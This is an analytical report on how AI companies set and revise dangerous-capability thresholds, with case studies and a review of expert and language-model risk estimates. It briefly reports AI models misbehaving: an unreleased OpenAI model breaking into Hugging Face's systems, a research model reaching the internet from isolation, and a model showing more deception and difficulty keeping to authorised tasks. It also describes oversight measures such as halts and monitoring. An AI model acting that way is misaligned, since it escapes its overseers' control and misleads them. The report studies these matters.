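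OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 announcement, defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. Given the right tools and access, the model must be able to do this without a person guiding each step.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes five criteria a capability must meet for OpenAI to track it. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like California's definition of a catastrophic risk, this definition specifies the size of a harm but not its probability.

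An internal group of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do about a model. Senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it can help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. To set its thresholds, the company identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then looks for the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in them. This is close to the method that Koessler and colleagues propose. The definition is nearer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's, but testers cannot observe expected harm. Google DeepMind therefore uses early warning tests with an alert level below the threshold. If a model reaches the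 alert level, the company prepares a response, which its own governance bodies review. The company aims to inform governments if a model over the threshold poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | AI research doubles the pace of progress | A model finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-protected systems | A model gives enough help with cyberattacks to add severe expected harm |
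| Who makes the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior management, advised by an internal group | The company |
| Who else looks at it | Board, trust and sometimes outside reviewers | A committee of the board | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, so a customer or regulator could not compare the two frameworks to learn which company's model poses the greater hacking risk.

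### Thresholds that the companies changed or dropped

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with two lists, one of what it will do itself and one of what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

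The argument has some force, but the threshold now commits the company to much less. Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one. If competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to match them. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies. It also says it can still pause in other circumstances.

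Some earlier changes were more technical. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing but no automatic safeguards. It had concluded that this ability, at the level it first chose, did not need the stricter protections. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer, which required its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute away from danger. Anthropic had found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and said that nobody could yet make such predictions with confidence. Removing the buffer was reasonable because nobody knew how to apply it, but informal estimates then had to replace it.

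The research threshold has changed most often. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, for dramatic acceleration. The current policy has no entry-level threshold. In April 2026, the company clarified that dramatic acceleration meant doubling the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers.

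In July, Anthropic dealt with a harder case. Suppose growth would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at 9-fold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, since 9-fold growth is 3-fold growth twice over, yet progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wants to detect a process in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next, and here the trend might just continue. The reasoning is sound, but the change took effect on 8 July, one week before the date of the models assessed in Anthropic's next Risk Report.

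OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, covered persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed that category, and OpenAI said it would deal with the problem through its rules for how models behave and its limits on political campaigning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes a similar category called harmful manipulation, with risk tiers for it as well as for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. These are the four risks that the European Code of Practice requires companies to consider, so a regulator in effect restored a category that OpenAI had chosen to leave out.

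### Safeguards for a threshold that nobody could rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a release if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the company had put in place a stricter set of protections called ASL-3.

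The evidence was ambiguous. In one trial described in Opus 4's system card (the technical report released with the model), people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. But the groups were small, and someone with a written plan would still have much to do to acquire a weapon.

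On 22 May, Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous answers and better security against theft of the model. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model.

Under the rule, an inconclusive test led to more protection, so nobody had to settle the question. This was a sensible place to put the burden of proof, because a company that had to add safeguards only after proving that its model was dangerous would gain by testing badly.

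Whether such a rule is affordable depends on the safeguards. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards and H the harm they would prevent if it has. They are worth having when:

p × H > C

If H is 100 times C, a probability of just over 1% is enough to justify acting. Filters use some computing power and inconvenience some biologists, so a company can switch them on when in doubt. Stopping development costs far more. If a company's rule were to stop whenever it could not rule out danger, it would be under great pressure to conclude that the model was safe.

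Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard eight days before it activated the protections. Under the amendment of 14 May, the protections no longer had to defend against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal the model. The company said that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees would be capable of a theft. This may well be right, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company changed a standard to correct it or because it was too difficult to meet, particularly when the change comes so close to the deadline.

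### Sixteen employees and the research threshold

By early 2026, Anthropic's models had passed most of its automated tests for the entry-level research threshold, so the tests could no longer show that a model was below it. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, Anthropic decided whether the model had crossed the threshold mainly by surveying 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after up to three months of work on the software and tools around it.

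Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said it was already possible. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. In the final count, none of the 16 thought it likely or already possible.

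The staff were well qualified to answer, since they used the model and knew what junior researchers do. But some probably did misunderstand the question, because "replace an entry-level researcher" can mean several things. A pilot with a few people might have caught the problem, which is why the Medical Research Council's protocol includes one.

The follow-up is harder to defend. Anthropic spoke to the people whose answers put the model over the threshold, so the conversations could only lower the count. Some of the eleven may have misunderstood the question too, or may have changed their minds after talking to a colleague who disagreed. Excluding two experts from the antibiotics pilot raised the same problem. Anthropic, like the pilot's analysts, deserves credit for reporting the original answers.

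The respondents also worked for Anthropic, whose model they were judging. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to make a documented case that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. There is no sign that this influenced anyone, but NICE would not let a drug company's employees decide whether the drug works.

Anthropic did not claim that the survey was strong evidence. That February, it said that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it had crossed the threshold. As in May 2025, the company did much of what the threshold required without deciding that a model had crossed it.

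### A threshold crossed by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the newer research threshold, which is based on doubling the rate of progress. Outsiders had already been arguing that it might have done so.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the company's August report that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On the same day, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

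The "twice as fast" figure does not settle whether the company crossed the threshold, although it sounds like the threshold. Anthropic compares progress with the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI was already helping a year earlier, so the true increase could be more than double. However, some of the acceleration may have come from extra staff and chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published evidence that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the confidential material.

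METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to private data, but few other people could check the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers speed up. That is a better reason than commercial secrecy alone, since the threshold exists because of the danger of acceleration. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

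In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) follows what happened next through the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In an earlier version, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a new version on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it said that this model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

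As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this by counting progress that Anthropic expects as well as what it observes. A forecast gives a company time to prepare, which it would not have if it recognised a threshold only after crossing it. But forecasting also makes the decision depend even more on judgement, and the policy does not specify how confident Anthropic must be.

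It is also unclear what the announcement triggered. Outside review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers a model over the threshold, and Anthropic had said its newest released model had not crossed it. The policy contains plans for this level of capability, including ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of the company's AI development, but most of these plans were already under way or did not depend on the announcement.

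On 30 November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy left that decision to the company.

The terms for outside reviewers vary from one review to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the same Risk Report, discloses that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic used neither power, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions. Even so, reviewers who need the company's permission to publish are in a weaker position than NICE's external assessment group, whose report NICE publishes whether or not the drug company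 likes it.

Anthropic has since begun to work with evaluators who have access similar to employees'. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to go beyond voluntary arrangements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include such evaluators, along with compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and an outside test

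OpenAI also went from being unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold to declaring that one had, but much faster. Capture-the-flag exercises test hacking ability by having a model break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and a later model scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it would plan as though every new model could reach the High level.

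On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. On 1 September, after more tests, it rated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

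Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August, between the two announcements, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A threshold constrains a company least when the company rewrites the consequences just as it reaches the threshold, though OpenAI had good reasons to revise a policy it had written before it had any model at this level. It later released the Critical-rated model with stronger safeguards.

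The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published an outside measurement on 1 December, three months after the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models took over the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers can safely try out attacks. They did so without human help in every run they completed, although the designers had secured the network and left no deliberate way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

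The institute says its results support the Critical rating for both models. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is particularly informative because it shows a change in ability on the same test. But nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were switched off, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The threshold also refers to many well-protected systems, and the test covered only one. The test therefore strengthens the case for the rating but doesn't fully establish it.

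The health care equivalent would be an independent trial that confirms a side effect the manufacturer had already admitted. That is reassuring, but an outside test would be more valuable for a model that a company had placed just below a threshold. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the July models comes closer to that case, although METR did not run a comparable public test.

### A model that missed a different standard

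In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it tended to behave rather than how capable it was. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that it had fallen short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks.

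The decision stopped a planned OpenAI release, so the company's internal standards clearly had some effect. But the *Preparedness Framework* defines its High and Critical levels by capability, so a reader could not use them to work out how much deception is too much, or how far GPT-6.1 Astra had missed the standard. NICE, by contrast, publishes reasons for its decisions, which critics can dispute.

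OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the checks that a model now has to pass. They come in three stages:

- During research, OpenAI trains models in isolated environments without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also order a halt, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds.
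- Before employees use a model, the company tests its alignment. It then monitors the model's behaviour closely.
- Before the public uses it, the company adds protections against misuse and against harmful behaviour by the model itself.

A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Some of these requirements followed from an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

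The company has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, says that some structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

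These stages fill a gap in the older approach, which concentrated on release. The 35-second limit is unusually concrete, and an auditor could test it. The alignment reviews are harder to check from outside, because OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

### Three dismissals and the role of an outside evaluator

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

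The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator that also reviewed Anthropic's report. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may have a duty to speak to an evaluator and still share something the rules protect. A company needs such rules because details of its models could help a competitor or an attacker.

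The dispute matters for thresholds because evaluators learn a good deal from talking to staff. METR can ask for documents only if it knows they exist. If employees are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, they will probably say less, whatever the truth about these three. A written agreement on what the evaluator may see and whom it may talk to would reduce that uncertainty. In its policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. But the policy still allows the company to protect confidential information, so it would not necessarily have prevented a similar dispute.

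### A shared limit measured by perplexity

Each of these thresholds belongs to a single company. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading developers agree on common limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control.

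Their suggested measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on capability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

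The measure is attractive because it gives one number for any language model, takes little compute to calculate, and doesn't require a survey of staff. It also usually falls smoothly as companies train larger models on more data. Unlike training compute, which measures only what went into a model, it measures a property of the finished model.

Companies would have to agree on the details, because the score depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Take a passage to which two models assign the same total probability, 1 in 2^40. If the first model splits it into 20 tokens and the second into 25, the scores are:

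2^(40/20) = 4.0

2^(40/25) = 3.0

If two models predict a passage equally well, the one that splits it into more tokens will look better when scored per token. Scoring per character would solve this problem. Choosing the text is harder. A model may score well on a passage because it saw it in training, so the test would need new or secret text, kept by someone all the companies trust.

Perplexity also has no obvious connection to exceeding human ability. People are poor at guessing the exact next token, and language models surpassed people at that task years before the models could do most office work. To choose a limit, companies would therefore have to test what models with a given score can do, so they would still need the capability tests that the single number was supposed to simplify.

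Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

That last objection seems the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at the limit would have a strong reason to put its effort into reinforcement learning. The compute thresholds in European and Californian law count the computation used for reinforcement learning, so they capture more on this point, although compute is the cruder measure.

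## Formal expert estimates of AI risk

Koessler and colleagues propose risk models that trace the steps from an AI system's ability to actual harm. These models require numerical estimates. In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published a method for producing them and a first attempt to apply it to cyberattacks. Like NICE's economic models, the method compares two scenarios, here with and without AI, and uses expert judgement where data are missing.

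### From a scenario to a sum of money

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories for cybersecurity allow 560 combinations. They keep a few that are plausible and likely to change if attackers use AI, most of which are common in past data. They then split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They also split the probability of success into the steps of an attack.

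Here is an invented example, in which criminals lock small firms' files and demand a ransom:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year, all attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 25% | 30% |
| Chance of then locking the important files | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage from each success | $5 million | $5 million |

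The expected damage each year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the damage:

Without AI: 100 × 2% × $5 million = $10 million

With AI: 150 × 3% × $5 million = $22.5 million

AI adds $12.5 million a year to the damage. The total more than doubles because the two changes, each modest on its own, multiply. Defenders can also use the steps to see where to act. If better backups halved the attackers' chance of locking the important files, the damage with AI would fall to $11.25 million a year, close to the level without AI.

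The figures for the case without AI come from past incidents and crime statistics, and a specialist reviews them. The team tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This shows that he was paying attention, but the other nine could still be wrong, because he could have made the same mistakes as the team.

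For the figures with AI, the method uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. An expert imagines a model that can solve a particular task more than nine times out of ten, can also solve every easier task, and usually fails at harder ones. The expert then estimates the chance that a criminal group with full access to this model would succeed at a given step, and repeats this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. A company that later tests a new model can look up the matching estimates without consulting the experts again.

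The experts follow the IDEA protocol. For each quantity they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range.

A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's distributions, calculates the total damage and repeats this many times. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so the result is a linear pool with equal weights. The simulation matters because best guesses can multiply to a misleading average. Suppose an expert thinks the damage from a successful attack is most likely $5 million but could be anything from $1 million to $30 million. The method gives such a quantity an average of:

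(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6 = (1 + 20 + 30) ÷ 6 = $8.5 million

With this average, the expected damage without AI rises from $10 million a year to $17 million.

### Nine experts and one kind of ransomware

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part, considering only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The experts gave estimates twice, before and after an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The scenario had ten quantities with five benchmark tasks each, so a full set was 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. The team says such an exercise takes weeks or months.

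To save time on the other eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five imaginary experts, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage. They were higher still for a hypothetical model that could do every task in both benchmarks the team used. The number of attacks, their success and the damage they caused all contributed to the increase. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

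The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The imaginary experts argued that the AI tools of the time would hinder a skilled attacker. This is possible, but the team found that part of the fall came from the shape of the ranges. The estimates without AI often had a long upper tail, which the imaginary experts tended to replace with a narrower, more even range. The formula above gives an average of $8.5 million for a best guess of $5 million and a range of $1 million to $30 million. With the same best guess and a range of $3 million to $7 million, the average is $5 million, so the damage appears to fall by 41%.

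The team could compare real and imaginary experts on the small-firm scenario, where their probabilities differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the imaginary experts' answers were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the imaginary experts' estimate. If the same pattern holds for the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

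The human answers had problems too, and each of the nine experts had a ninth of the panel's weight. An expert who disagrees with everyone else has reason to give a wider range, but only some did so. One expert estimated a quantity with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently ignoring the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

The model also assumes that attackers have complete access to the AI, as if it had no safeguards, and that defenders do not react. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, objected that attacks might multiply if they became very profitable, and that firms losing money would improve their defences. The person who replied accepted this but doubted that asking experts directly for the total risk would be better, because experts interpret even very narrow questions differently.

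Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They recommend using the results to make comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. This is sensible, but a risk threshold needs an absolute number. A regulator that set a limit of $20 million a year could not use a model whose estimate changes tenfold with the choice of panel.

### The yearly chance of an epidemic

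*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey about a much rarer event. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a certain level of ability.

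The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

The experts also estimated the risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%, or 0.4% with two sets of precautions in place. Under these precautions, AI companies would keep their best models closed and protect them against users who try to get round the safeguards, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers and orders. Regulators need this kind of estimate to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost, although it depends on the experts' view of how well the precautions would work.

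Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that when the institute surveyed 77 people for a later study, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the later study used a different panel and defined the event slightly more broadly. Forecasters might also have good reason to revise a conditional estimate once the condition is met. Someone who expects AI to pass the test in 2032 probably imagines a model with the other abilities of a 2032 model. If a model passes in 2025 without them, passing means less than the forecaster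 assumed. The cyber study may have the same problem, because its experts had to infer a model's general abilities from the hardest task it could solve.

### Panels of language models

Expert panels are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replace the whole panel with language models. A single model plays five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate, a range and written reasons. Another copy of the model summarises the answers without names, and the five experts then revise their answers.

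The researchers first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They took the published scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score, and asked a panel to predict it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the experts, the correlation between predicted and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from always guessing the average of the other scores. This test used only one round of answers, so it does not show whether the discussion helps.

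Most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI systems had taken the benchmark. When the researchers hid all the names, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. Lorenz and Fritz reasonably take this as a sign that the panels use the evidence they are given. It also suggests that the task was manageable because anyone who knows roughly how good the latest models are can place a missing score between its neighbours.

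Estimating harm is a different task from predicting benchmark scores. To predict next year's ransomware damage, a panel has to estimate how many criminals will switch to AI, what their victims will pay and how quickly firms will improve their security. Benchmark scores do not depend on any of these, so a panel could predict every score correctly and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the number of attackers.

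The second test was agreement with human panels. Lorenz and Fritz reproduced three studies:

- In an earlier SaferAI study of how much AI helps criminals to write malware, two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by only 5.
- In the ransomware study, which Fritz had co-written, the language models' probabilities were close to the experts', but their estimates of the number of attackers and attempts diverged.
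- In a study of melting ice sheets, the models' median for the rise in sea level by 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the experts' 120.

The language models and experts agreed most closely on probabilities near a known starting point. Their agreement is also fairly weak evidence of accuracy, because the models learn from what experts have written and may repeat their mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz accept that none of their tests can prove that an estimate of an unobservable quantity is right.

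The method's real advantage is that someone can inspect the work and repeat it. In the ransomware study, the briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. The question concerned the $550,000, but most of the imaginary experts started from the average over all victims:

30% × $550,000 = $165,000

The researchers found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Nine busy specialists would be unlikely to reconvene to redo one ambiguous question.

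The five simulated experts are less independent than their job titles imply. When the same model played different experts, their answers initially differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and by only 0.5 points after they saw the summary. When different models played the same expert, the average difference was 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. A panel played by one model is therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts, so the narrow range of its final answers is not a reason to trust them.

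### Two larger surveys

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts about the thresholds themselves. They invited 379 people, mostly from a network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. In autumn 2024, 166 of them took part, rating 98 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different thresholds should serve different purposes. They wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a model had crossed a threshold, companies to say publicly when their models had crossed one, and governments to be able to enforce the thresholds. They also worried about companies' conflicts of interest.

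The participants disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold, how many levels there should be, and how much to rely on training compute. Most agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. As Daniels found in health care, there was broad support for a fair process but much less agreement about where any threshold should be.

This was an opinion survey, not a structured elicitation. Patient outcomes will eventually show whether a doctor's estimate of ten-year survival was accurate, but no future event will show whether governments ought to help set thresholds. Expertise also counts for less on such a question. The researchers ran a public consultation alongside the survey to collect other views. They acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because they never asked directly whether thresholds are appropriate.

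The second survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), did ask for probabilities. It was a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. For each of 24 types of AI risk, the experts distributed probability across five levels of harm that it might cause in the next five years. The worst level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

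The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if current practices continue. The figure was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated that with practical precautions in place, five risks would remain above 10% and none would fall below 5%. They held AI developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks, and considered users and the general public most vulnerable to them.

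The study used rounds, feedback and probability distributions, like the Delphi version of structured elicitation. However, its questions covered whole categories of risk, which an elicitation protocol would have broken into smaller parts. For the worst level of harm, one expert might have imagined a million deaths and another a $100 billion loss. Those figures equate one death with $100,000, so an expert who thought about money could reach the worst level with what most people would consider far less harm.

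The totals are also hard to take literally. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one within five years would be:

1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

The true implied figure is lower because the categories overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI, for example, could count under two of them. But the calculation shows why readers should not treat the 18 figures as separate forecasts and add them up. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The results are better suited to deciding which risks to study first, which was the study's purpose.

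### Whether anyone can be calibrated about an event nobody has seen

The main objection to all these estimates of harm is that nobody can check them. Judging an expert's calibration requires comparing their estimates with many outcomes, and no one has yet seen an epidemic caused with the help of AI.

Waiting would not help much. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic favours the first expert, but only slightly:

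0.997 ÷ 0.985 = 1.012

It would take about 190 such years to favour the first expert by ten to one.

Defenders of formal estimates reply that researchers can check the individual steps in an estimate even if they can't check the total. For example, a man-made epidemic requires someone who can make a virus, and researchers can test whether AI helps people do the laboratory work. They can also score experts on questions with known answers, as in Cooke's classical method.

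The study by Parry and colleagues is a good test of this reply. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some without their biological safeguards. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

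| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected the language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. A panel of language models that reproduced their forecasts exactly would have been equally inaccurate.

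The trial's percentages come to about five successful people in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The trial also used much weaker models than those of late 2026. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with little biological training performed as well as experts or better when they used language models for biology tasks on a computer.

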